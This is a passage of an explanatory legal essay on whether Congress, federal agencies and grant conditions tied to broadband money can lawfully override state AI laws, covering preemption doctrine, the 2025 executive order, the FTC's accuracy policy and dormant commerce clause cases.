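# Constitutional limits on federal efforts to override state AI laws

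## How Congress and federal agencies can override state AI laws

The United States has no general federal statute regulating artificial intelligence, but more than half of the states have enacted some kind of AI law, according to *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), a filing by a civil-liberties research group. Some of these laws punish deepfakes, some require companies to tell consumers when AI has helped make a decision about them, and a few impose duties on developers of the most capable models. Since 2025, President Donald Trump and members of Congress have tried to override many of these laws, mainly arguing that fifty sets of rules make it harder to build and sell AI.

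A state legislature may pass laws on any subject unless the Constitution or federal law prevents it, while Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists. But when Congress acts within those powers, the Supremacy Clause in Article VI makes its law override any state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption, and it comes in several kinds.

Congress can override state laws by saying so explicitly in a statute, which is called express preemption. The clearest AI example is the moratorium that the House of Representatives passed in 2025, a ten-year ban on states enforcing their AI laws. TechFreedom (2025), a technology-policy think tank, quotes two of the moratorium's defenders, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, describing it as express preemption.

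Field preemption does not require such a clause. Federal regulation of a subject can be so thorough that courts infer that Congress left the states no room to regulate it. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that nuclear safety is such a field, so a state law setting radiation-safety standards for AI software that runs a reactor would almost certainly be preempted, even if it copied the federal rules word for word. No comparably thorough federal regulation exists for AI in general.

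Conflict preemption also works without an express clause. It applies when a party cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. Suppose a state required chatbot companies to deceive their customers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, so no company could comply with both. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has tried to make roughly this argument about a Colorado law, but the argument has difficulties, which are discussed below.

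### The 2025 order

After two attempts at a moratorium failed in Congress, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court on the grounds that they burden interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or on any other ground the Attorney General finds. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. Commerce was to deny states with listed laws certain federal broadband money, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants. Within 90 days after the list appeared, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to open a proceeding on a disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting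 state standards. The FTC had to explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs". Two White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would leave in place otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

The AI executive order does not itself preempt state law. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, points out that the President did not claim to override state law, but told his subordinates to look for ways to do so. He could not have overridden it alone under the leading case, *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of a group of Mexican nationals whom state police had never told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush issued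 a memorandum directing state courts to comply, and Texas refused. The Supreme Court sided with Texas because a President's power to bind the states must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and Bush had neither. The Court has let presidential agreements with foreign governments displace state law, but in *Medellín* it confined those cases to a narrow practice of settling claims between countries, which is very different from setting domestic policy on software.

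So the order's force depends on what the agencies do under powers they already had, and they started slowly. The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. Commerce and the FTC missed their 11 March deadline, as Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported, and in June Commerce had still published neither its list nor the notice on broadband money. The FCC's 90 days do not start until the list exists. Even then, Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* advised companies that listing a state law would not invalidate it. Someone has to sue and a court has to grant an injunction. Bullock expected the task force to find few existing federal regulations it could use, because few of them concern AI and because any company facing heavy costs under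 a state law that they did preempt could already have sued.

### What Congress may enact

Congress has much stronger authority to override state AI laws, but the anti-commandeering rule limits how it can do so. Congress may regulate private parties, but it may not order states to pass laws or to refrain from passing them. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), which arose when New Jersey wanted to lift its ban on sports betting and the sports leagues sued to stop it. The Court struck down a 1992 federal statute that forbade states to authorize such betting. Earlier cases had involved orders to act, such as a demand that states legislate on radioactive waste. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, thought an order to refrain was no different.

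The leagues had argued that the statute was ordinary preemption, and Alito responded with a two-part test that applies to any federal ban on state AI laws. First, a preempting law must exercise a power that the Constitution gives to Congress. The Supremacy Clause does not meet this requirement, because it only ranks valid laws and gives Congress no power to make them. Second, the law must be best read as regulating private parties rather than states.

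The House moratorium of 2025 would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce". Congress's enumerated power to regulate interstate commerce covers these systems because developers sell them across state lines. That power also reaches local activity when its combined effect on the national market is large.

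It is harder to say whether the ban regulated private parties. Its text addressed only states, and the House attached no federal safety standard or licensing scheme to it. Alito had faulted the betting statute on similar grounds, because it gave people who wanted to run a sportsbook no federal right to do so and imposed no federal duty on them. A critic can argue that a ban on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them, likewise does nothing but command the states.

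Defenders of the moratorium have a good reply in *Murphy*. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which Congress passed as part of a decision to leave fares to the market, provides that no state may enact or enforce a law relating to an airline's rates, routes or services. That also sounds like an order to states, but Alito treated it as valid preemption because, he wrote, it gives airlines "a federal right to engage in certain conduct", subject only to federal constraints. The moratorium would have worked in the same way. A developer sued by a state attorney general under a state AI law could have pleaded the federal statute and won, whereas the 1992 law in *Murphy* gave a New Jersey bookmaker no such defense.

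The disagreement is then about how much the phrase about federal constraints requires. When airlines were freed from state fare regulation, they were still subject to federal safety inspections and federal rules on unfair practices. AI developers are subject to the FTC Act, civil-rights statutes and copyright law, which is probably enough, though almost none of that law was written with AI in mind. *Murphy* does not require Congress to replace each state rule with a federal one, and such a requirement would cast doubt on the airline statute, which was meant to stop any government from setting fares. Still, the Court has never considered a ban this broad with so little federal law in its place, and a judge sympathetic to the objection could distinguish the airline statute. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, goes further and calls the moratorium "likely unconstitutional",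 though he does not state the legal ground. No court had to decide the question, because the Senate, after reworking the moratorium into a condition on broadband money, removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

The next serious proposal was a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released for comment on 4 June 2026, before formal introduction (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states for three years from crafting or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*), and would codify existing federal AI programs (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*,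 2026).

This design is safer under *Murphy*. The large developers take on federal obligations in exchange for freedom from state ones, which is how preemption normally works. The old objection still partly applies to smaller developers, who would gain the freedom without the obligations, but they would be in much the same position as the airlines. A bar on *crafting* laws sounds more like the order New Jersey successfully challenged than a bar on enforcement does, but the difference is unlikely to matter, since the airline statute pairs "enact" with "enforce" and Alito did not treat the wording as decisive.

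The draft is also narrower than the moratorium. On an ordinary reading, a state law about how an employer or a lender uses an AI system does not target the development of models. Some laws could be disputed, such as a state rule that requires an employer to obtain test results that only the developer can supply. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, which is an objection to the policy rather than to Congress's power to enact it.

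In July, House members introduced a stand-alone bill based on the draft that includes audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). At the end of that month, Congress had still passed no law preempting state AI legislation, according to EPIC. A Senate draft followed in September 2026, and House bills followed in November. Each proposal must meet the same two requirements, and none can displace a state law until the proposal is enacted.

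### A state's own use of AI

States also regulate their own use of AI. Connecticut, for example, requires its agencies to inventory the AI systems they use and assess their effects. Read literally, the House moratorium might have covered such a rule, because it is a state law regulating automated decision systems, which agencies usually buy in interstate commerce.

A court probably would not have read it that way. A rule governing state agencies restricts no private party, so a federal ban on it would give private parties no right like the airlines'. The ban would only instruct a state on how to run its own government, which is where the anti-commandeering rule applies most strongly. Courts also look for an unmistakable statement from Congress before concluding that it meant to intrude there. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), a federal statute prevented states from barring "any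 entity" from the telecommunications business. The Supreme Court held that Missouri could still bar its own towns, because Congress had not plainly said that it was interfering between a state and its subdivisions.

Congress can regulate state agencies through laws that also cover private parties. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court upheld federal privacy rules for drivers' records that bound both state motor departments and private resellers of the data. On the same reasoning, a federal testing standard for every organisation that uses AI in hiring could bind a state personnel office. The moratorium and the three-year freeze are different because they remove state rules without setting a common standard for users. The freeze also focuses on development, so it would have little effect on a state's internal rules. The most likely dispute would arise if a state used its purchasing contracts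 to make developers build their models differently.

### Agencies need power from Congress

An agency can also preempt state law, but only with authority that Congress has given it. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the FCC had ordered state regulators to use its method of depreciating telephone equipment when they set local rates, arguing that the states' methods frustrated federal policy. The Supreme Court held that an agency has no power to act, let alone preempt state law, until Congress confers it, and that Congress had reserved local telephone service to the states. In *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019), a case about warnings on a bone drug, the Court added that an agency can displace a state rule only through action that carries the force of law and falls within its delegated authority, so merely objecting to a state law is not enough.

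This nearly rules out the FCC's part in the 2025 order. The Communications Act lets the agency regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. Bullock adds that the FCC had never before claimed significant authority over AI development, and that the Supreme Court has made creative readings of old statutes harder to defend. Courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of statutes, and agencies need clear authorization for decisions of great importance. Even some supporters of preemption agree that the FCC is the wrong route. Lawrence Spiwak, who firmly supports preempting state AI laws, studied the precedents and called the attempt to do it through the Communications Act "a Quixotic exercise in futility". TechFreedom, which also wants preemption, told the White House that it has to come from Congress, not the FCC. It says courts would not uphold FCC preemption of state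 AI laws that have no direct impact on communications networks, which would leave few laws, if any, that the agency could preempt.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC has a better starting point, because Section 5 covers nearly every business that sells to the public. On 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote, it released a proposed policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems (FTC, 2026). Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the several steps of the reasoning in detail.

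A representation, omission or practice is deceptive under Section 5 if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning that it matters to the consumer's choices. The FTC maintains that AI companies tell the public, both outright and by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers and pursue the user's objectives. In its view, a company breaks that promise if it deliberately steers its system towards some other objective without disclosing this, for example by adjusting factual answers to make up for historical injustices. If a model invents a citation because the technology is imperfect, the FTC sees no deception unless the company misdescribed how often this happens.

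The FTC does not accept compliance with a state law as a defence for steering an AI system. Its main example is Colorado's revised Artificial Intelligence Act, which Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* identifies as S.B. 26-189. The FTC says the act could make AI companies liable for discriminatory results when customers use their products. To avoid that liability, a developer might alter its model's outputs so that they affect different groups more evenly. The FTC reasons that the developer has deceived users if they do not know about the change, and that a state law that *requires* a firm to deceive its consumers conflicts with Section 5 and is preempted.

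That argument has a gap, because the fact that Colorado's law might tempt a developer to deceive people does not mean the law requires it. In December 2025, Bullock made a similar point about the original act, arguing that it prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful and that nothing in it dictated an untruthful output. The revision seems to leave even less to object to because, by Moriarty's account, it uses existing federal and state civil-rights law as the standard.

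The FTC itself created the larger difficulty. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the agency concedes that a company can avoid liability through truthful statements about its model's aims, provided they make clear that the model puts other objectives ahead of those users would expect. For example, a firm might sell software for ranking job applicants and adjust the rankings to avoid illegal age discrimination. If the firm discloses this to employers prominently and in terms they understand, it misleads no one and complies with both Colorado law and the FTC's policy.

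That rules out the stronger form of conflict preemption, which applies when a company cannot comply with both federal and state law. The Supreme Court considered much the same question in cases on drug labels. In 2009, a brand-name drug maker lost because it could have added the warning by itself, but in 2011 makers of generic drugs escaped state-law claims because they could not strengthen their warnings without federal help. An AI company is in a position like the brand-name maker's, since it can publish a disclosure without anyone's permission.

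The remaining argument, that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purposes of the FTC Act, has some merit. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC might argue that state liability pushes developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully or to administer consistently, which makes undisclosed distortion more common. The strength of this argument depends on how demanding the duty to disclose turns out to be. The FTC would not accept a line buried in the terms of service, and Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) interprets the proposal as requiring a company to repeat its disclosure clearly and conspicuously. It is unclear whether a general notice that outputs comply with anti-discrimination law would be enough. If almost no disclosure could satisfy the agency, the conflict would start to look real, but there would also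 be more reason to suspect that the agency had manufactured it.

The precedents lean against the FTC. Section 5 has no clause displacing state law, and TechFreedom (2026) cites a long-standing view that state laws on unfair and deceptive practices stand unless they and the federal law cannot both operate. Every state has its own consumer-protection law, and the FTC often enforces alongside the states. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* adds that courts presume against preemption unless displacing state law was Congress's clear purpose. Moriarty notes that the Supreme Court has narrowed obstacle preemption since the 1988 case on which the FTC relies. He also notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. The agency itself concludes only that state law yields "to the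 extent it conflicts" with a federal scheme, which is true of every state law.

Even if the FTC prevailed on all of these points, its policy statement could not preempt Colorado's act, because it only explains how the agency means to apply a statute and lacks the force of law that *Merck* requires. Any preemption would have to come from Section 5 itself, as a court interprets it. Another part of the FTC Act lets the agency write binding rules against specific deceptive practices, but that procedure takes much longer, and the agency has not used it here. EPIC objects that the statement discourages companies from obeying state law by threatening them with enforcement if they do, whatever a court might later decide. Federal policing of AI models' output faces a separate free-speech objection.

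A month after comments closed on 31 July 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. Even a final version would mostly provide an argument for others to use, especially a company that raises Section 5 of the FTC Act as a defence when Colorado sues it.

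## When federal money can be conditioned on a state's AI laws

Congress can offer a state money to give up an AI law instead of overriding the law. A spending condition, or a requirement a state must meet to receive federal money, binds only a state that takes the money, while preemption applies whether or not the state agrees. A state can refuse the grant and keep enforcing its law. The anti-commandeering rule therefore does not forbid spending conditions, as long as the state really is free to refuse.

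The federal money at issue in the dispute over AI laws has mostly been for broadband. In 2021 Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) to bring high-speed internet to places without it. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) runs the program. In June 2025 NTIA made the states redo their plans under rules that favored cheaper technology, and it withdrew approval for uses other than building networks, such as digital skills classes. Louisiana had planned to spend its full allotment of about $1.36 billion, according to the law firm Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA's BEAD 'Benefit of the Bargain' Rule* (2025). After new bidding it needed only $498 million for construction. Roughly $21 billion, known as non-deployment funds, was left over nationwide.

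The Senate tried to use BEAD money first. In June 2025 it was considering the House moratorium under a budget procedure that excludes measures with no budgetary effect, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the moratorium as a funding condition. The final drafts would have added $500 million to BEAD. As Bullock explains, a state would have risked its BEAD funding by regulating AI only if it had accepted part of this new money. The Senate removed the provision before passing the bill.

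Section 5(a) of the 2025 order revived the idea of conditioning federal money on a state's AI laws, but it offered no new money that a state could decline. It directed the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

### The limits on spending conditions

The leading case is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had decided to withhold 5 percent of certain highway grants from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued. The Supreme Court upheld the condition and listed the limits that a spending condition must respect.

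The spending must serve the general welfare, a judgment courts leave almost entirely to Congress. Congress must also state the condition unambiguously. This rule comes from a 1981 case in which the Court compared a federal grant to a contract, since a state cannot knowingly accept terms it has no way to discover. The condition must relate to the federal interest in the program. South Dakota did not dispute this point, and the Court found the link direct because highway money is partly meant to make travel safe, and differing drinking ages gave teenagers a reason to drive across state lines to drink. No other constitutional provision may bar the condition, so Congress could not, for example, pay states to discriminate by race. Finally, the financial pressure must not amount to compulsion.

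The limit on compulsion had little practical effect until *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). In the Affordable Care Act, Congress offered states new money to extend Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for people with low incomes, to many more adults. A state that refused could lose all its existing Medicaid money as well. Seven justices found this unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head" because it put more than 10 percent of an average state's budget at stake. South Dakota had risked less than half of one percent of its budget in *Dole*. Roberts did not say at what point between those figures a threat becomes unconstitutional. He also objected that Congress was using money for an established program to push states into what he considered a new one.

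Two of these limits are easy to satisfy for AI, because promoting the AI industry plausibly serves the general welfare and nothing in the Constitution prevents a state from repealing an AI law. The Court in *Dole* upheld the drinking-age condition even though it assumed that Congress might lack the power to set a national drinking age directly. A funding condition on state AI laws may therefore be valid even if *Murphy* might not let Congress order the same result.

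### Whether the money is coercive

West Virginia is among the states with the most to lose relative to their budgets. McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, estimates its non-deployment funds at 2.8 percent of a $20.4 billion state budget, or about $570 million. California has a much smaller share of its budget at stake. The California Public Utilities Commission puts the state's BEAD allocation at about $1.86 billion, and Fierce Network (2026), a telecommunications news site, reports approved construction awards of $1.42 billion. The remaining $440 million or so is about 0.14 percent of the state's roughly $321 billion budget for 2025–26.

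| Case or state | Money at stake | Share of one year's state budget |
|---|---|---|
| South Dakota in *Dole* | 5% of certain highway grants | under 0.5% |
| Average state in *NFIB* | all federal Medicaid money | over 10% |
| West Virginia under section 5(a) | about $570 million | 2.8% |
| California under section 5(a) | about $440 million | about 0.14% |

If anything, these shares overstate the pressure from section 5(a), because BEAD money is paid once, while Medicaid money comes every year. Spread over five years, West Virginia's loss would be about 0.6 percent of its budget each year, close to the figure in *Dole*.

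States have a better argument about the structure of the threat. NTIA told each state its BEAD allocation in June 2023, and states made plans for the money before the order tied part of it to an unrelated policy. This resembles the threat to existing Medicaid funds in *NFIB*, and Bullock considers the plan arguably coercive. But Roberts relied on the size of the loss as well as its structure, so a court would have to extend *NFIB* considerably to strike down a condition that puts 3 percent of one year's budget at risk. McGrail, who works for an AI safety advocacy group and thinks the order's plan is unlawful, still expects the coercion argument to fail.

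On Bullock's reading of the Senate's final drafts, the coercion argument would have been weaker still, because a state could have protected all its existing BEAD money by declining its share of the new $500 million. That share would average about $9 million across the 56 states and territories in the program. Democrats read the text differently. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Cruz's language held all $42 billion "hostage". If she was right, West Virginia would have risked its whole allocation of about $1.2 billion, or 6 percent of a year's budget. That percentage is still lower than the one in *NFIB*, but close enough to make the structural objection worth litigating.

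### Whether broadband money relates to AI laws

Relatedness is the stronger objection. The order's theory is that AI applications need fast networks, so state laws that hold back AI also reduce the value of the networks that BEAD pays for. Bullock finds this implausible, because a law that makes AI companies publish information about their models has no obvious effect on a company laying cable. McGrail adds that the theory has no clear limit. Cryptocurrency also runs over the internet, so NTIA could use the same reasoning to withhold broadband money from states with strict cryptocurrency laws.

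The condition in *Dole* was much more directly related to its grant, since a teenager who drives home drunk endangers people on the roads that the grant pays for. To connect an AI law to BEAD, the government has to argue that the law will lead to fewer AI products, that people will then want less internet service, and that rural networks will suffer as a result. Most households that BEAD serves would presumably want a connection anyway.

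That may not be enough to win, since the Supreme Court has never struck down a grant condition solely for being unrelated to the program. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting in *Dole*, would have let Congress set conditions only on how states spend the money. Both AI conditions would fail her test, but no other justice joined her opinion.

The Senate drafts were somewhat easier to defend than the order, because they would have let states spend the new money on AI infrastructure. Congress could reasonably decline to fund such projects in states whose laws it expected to hold AI back. It would have been harder to justify putting older rural internet money at risk for the same reason.

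### Whether NTIA may add the condition

The two versions differ most on clear notice. The Senate's condition would have been in a statute, which any state could read before accepting the money. States might have complained that the text left unclear how much they risked by taking a share of the $500 million, as the disagreement over Cantwell's reading suggests. A court could have resolved that ambiguity in the states' favor and left the rest of the condition in place.

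The BEAD statute never mentions AI. NTIA could announce its terms before a state takes the money, but McGrail argues this is not enough, because notice must come from the statute itself or from rules it clearly authorizes. So the constitutional question depends on whether Congress gave NTIA the power to impose an AI condition.

The order cites two subsections of the statute, 47 U.S.C. § 1702. Subsection (e) requires NTIA to find, before approving a state's plan, that the proposed use of the money is in the "public interest" and "effectuates the purposes" of the act. Subsection (f) lists what the money may buy, including new networks, maps of existing coverage, wiring for apartment buildings and affordable devices. The list ends with "any use determined necessary" by the head of NTIA to advance the program's goals. Under a generous reading, these provisions let the agency consider anything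 that affects the value of broadband, including state AI laws.

The states have the better reading. The public-interest test in subsection (e) applies to a proposed *use of funds*, and a state's chatbot regulations do not change a plan to buy laptops for a library. The last item in subsection (f) widens what a state may buy, and courts usually read such catch-all phrases in light of the specific items before them. McGrail also relies on Congress's formula for dividing the money, which is based mainly on how many places in each state lack service. If a state does not use its full share, NTIA must redistribute the rest under the same formula. If NTIA could disqualify states for unrelated policies, it could override that formula at will.

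The statute, as McGrail describes it, sends unused money back through the formula, with no separate rule for savings. That weighs against an argument the government might make, that no state has a settled claim to the leftover money because it exists only as a result of NTIA's cost cutting. If a court still found the text unclear, the states could invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress and is also an obstacle for the FCC. They could also invoke the presumption against displacing state law in fields that states have traditionally regulated, such as consumer protection.

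NTIA has already used a grant condition to limit enforcement of state laws on a different subject. According to NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), a state that signs the November 2025 BEAD terms agrees, under Condition 50, not to enforce laws on broadband prices or net neutrality (the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally) against any company building with BEAD money. The promise covers the company's service anywhere in the state for as long as its grant carries federal obligations.

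California accepted $1.4 billion in November 2026 while contesting the clause (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). The state's utilities commission said it could not waive its legal duties. NTIA replied that the award's terms were the entire agreement (The Dispute Index, 2026, *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition*). Condition 50 at least concerns the companies and the service that BEAD funds, so even if a court upheld it, an AI condition would be harder to defend.

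### The Rhode Island ruling and the barriers to a BEAD lawsuit

The closest precedent comes from immigration. In 2025 the Department of Transportation, following an executive order on "sanctuary" jurisdictions, tried to require every grant recipient to help enforce federal immigration law. A group of states sued and won a preliminary injunction. Bullock recounts that in November 2025 the federal district court in Rhode Island ruled the conditions unlawful on three grounds. They exceeded the department's authority under the statutes that created the grants. They were "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on how agencies make decisions. And they violated the Constitution's Spending Clause, the source of the limits in *Dole*. When Bullock wrote in December 2025, no appeals court had yet upheld the ruling, and a district court's decision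 does not bind other courts.

States that lost BEAD money would want to make the same three arguments, but Congress gave NTIA unusual protection. Section 1702(o) exempts the agency's BEAD decisions from the APA, which probably rules out the claim that a decision was arbitrary. Section 1702(n) sends challenges to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. That court must affirm NTIA's decision unless it resulted from corruption, fraud or similar misconduct, which does not include a sincere misreading of the statute.

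States could reply that subsection (n) does not cover a decision outside NTIA's powers, because such a decision is not made "under this section". Courts sometimes accept that argument. But in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), a case about a license to store nuclear waste, the Supreme Court stressed that this kind of review is narrow and refused it because Congress had provided another route to court. The states' best response is that the route in subsection (n) is no substitute, because it does not let them argue that NTIA lacked the power to act.

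The constitutional claims have a better chance of being heard, because courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred constitutional challenges. A state could therefore use the clear-notice rule to raise the statutory question, arguing that it had no constitutional notice of an AI condition because the BEAD statute does not authorize one. The judge would then have to interpret the statute to decide the constitutional claim. McGrail expects the statutory arguments to settle the matter if a court reaches them, but he accepts that the constitutional ones could become more important if subsection (n) prevents that.

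### Other federal grants

Section 5(b) of the order covers more money but is much vaguer. It requires every agency to review its discretionary grants, those over which it has some choice. According to ISE Magazine's *New Executive Order Ties State AI Laws to BEAD Non-Deployment Funding*, agencies are to consider requiring states either not to enact conflicting AI laws or to promise not to enforce existing ones while the funding lasts. Bullock puts federal grants to state and local governments at about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. The order set no deadline for the review.

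Whether such a condition is lawful will depend on the statute behind each grant. Some statutes give an agency so much freedom that it could refuse a grant for almost any reason. It would also be much easier to show that a condition on AI laws is related to the purpose of a program that funds AI research than to one that funds bridges. Most grants lack BEAD's protections against lawsuits, so states could use all three arguments that succeeded in Rhode Island.

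### What NTIA has done so far

In February 2026, a month before Commerce missed its deadline, NTIA's chief of staff said the agency was trying to narrow the definition of an "onerous" law. In June, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised Congress guidance on the leftover money "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

The notice issued on 3 September dealt only with a new round of construction for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026), it left other uses of the money to later guidance, which will also have to identify the states barred over their AI laws. NTIA wants to know what the new round will cost before it issues that guidance, and the process could take nine months. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance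 Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) includes one outside estimate that the round will cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave between $12 billion and $15 billion of the $21 billion at stake. At the end of September a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for the guidance, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

There were no reports through December 2026 of a state losing BEAD money over an AI law. This is weak evidence about whether the condition is lawful, because NTIA has not yet told any state how it may spend its non-deployment funds.

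The threat has still influenced some legislatures. In spring 2026, Louisiana lawmakers withdrew several AI bills after hearing that administration officials opposed them and might withhold the state's BEAD money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). One bill would have regulated insurers' use of AI, and another would have required employers to disclose when they use AI to automate work. Vincent Cox, a Republican who dropped two bills, said "our rural parishes need broadband". Some Missouri lawmakers hesitated over an AI bill because they feared losing $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

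Courts can do little about this kind of pressure, because a legislature that drops a bill after a warning has no agency decision to challenge. The pressure also defeats the purpose of the clear-notice rule, since Louisiana's lawmakers had to choose before NTIA had said which laws would cost them money. The warnings have had less effect elsewhere. Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI despite it, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

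## Whether state AI laws place too great a burden on interstate commerce

A court can strike down a state AI law even if Congress has passed no law on the subject and the state has taken no federal money. The Supreme Court has long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against interstate trade or unduly burden it. Lawyers call this limit the dormant commerce clause because it applies when Congress has not legislated. The 2025 order directed the Justice Department's task force to use it against state AI laws, and companies can raise it in their own lawsuits.

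The doctrine's core rule bars states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses in favor of their own. A state that does so will generally lose in court unless it can show that its law is narrowly tailored to a legitimate local purpose and that no reasonable neutral rule would serve that purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023). Few AI laws raise this problem. Jed Stiglitz, who directs Cornell's Center for Law and AI, told Axios for *Why Trump's AI order could crumble in court* (2025) that it is "difficult" to see discrimination as the purpose of laws about public safety or bias.

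A state also may not regulate commerce wholly outside its borders. The Supreme Court's main cases on this rule concerned prices. Connecticut, for example, required out-of-state beer suppliers to affirm that their prices in Connecticut were no higher than in neighboring states. The Court struck down that law in 1989, partly because it controlled what brewers could charge in other states.

Pike balancing applies to laws that treat locals and outsiders alike. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), Arizona had ordered a company to pack its Arizona cantaloupes inside the state so buyers would know where the fruit came from. The company already packed them just across the border in California and would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new plant. The Supreme Court sided with the company and said courts should uphold an even-handed law with only incidental effects on interstate commerce unless the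 burden is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

### The votes in *Ross*

The Court's most important recent decision on the doctrine is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in pens too small to turn around in, wherever the farm was. Because California imports almost all its pork, most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate, so they relied on its effects outside California and on *Pike*. They lost 5–4, but the justices divided differently on each point, according to the decision's syllabus.

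| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is a law almost automatically invalid if it controls commerce outside the state? | None | All nine |
| Had the producers plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Barrett | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
| Can judges weigh that kind of burden against this law's benefits? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Sotomayor, Kagan | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
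| Should the courts dismiss the suit? | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett, Sotomayor, Kagan | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson |

Five justices saw a substantial burden and six were willing to weigh it against the law's benefits, but the producers lost because only four justices held both views. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who could have been the fifth, thought the burden was substantial but that no judge could compare it with Californians' moral objection to cruelty.

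States can point out that the Court unanimously rejected a broad rule against state laws with out-of-state effects, and that the majority urged "extreme caution" before striking down a law that does not discriminate. Companies can reply that the majority left the "courtroom door open" to such challenges. The Congressional Research Service concludes that challengers must now allege discrimination before a court will do any balancing, which seems to go further than the opinions do.

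Barrett's reasoning may help a company that challenges an AI law. The benefit of an AI safety law, if any, is fewer injuries or less damage from cyberattacks, which is easier to compare with compliance costs than a moral objection is. A challenger who persuaded her of this might have found five votes, but only to let the suit continue. Roberts wanted to send the pork case back for a lower court to do the balancing, rather than strike down the law himself.

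### A model built once for the whole country

The best-known argument against state AI laws under this doctrine comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, two of its staff, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), argue that because a developer trains a model once and releases it everywhere, a state that regulates how developers test or document their models is regulating the product that people in every other state will use.

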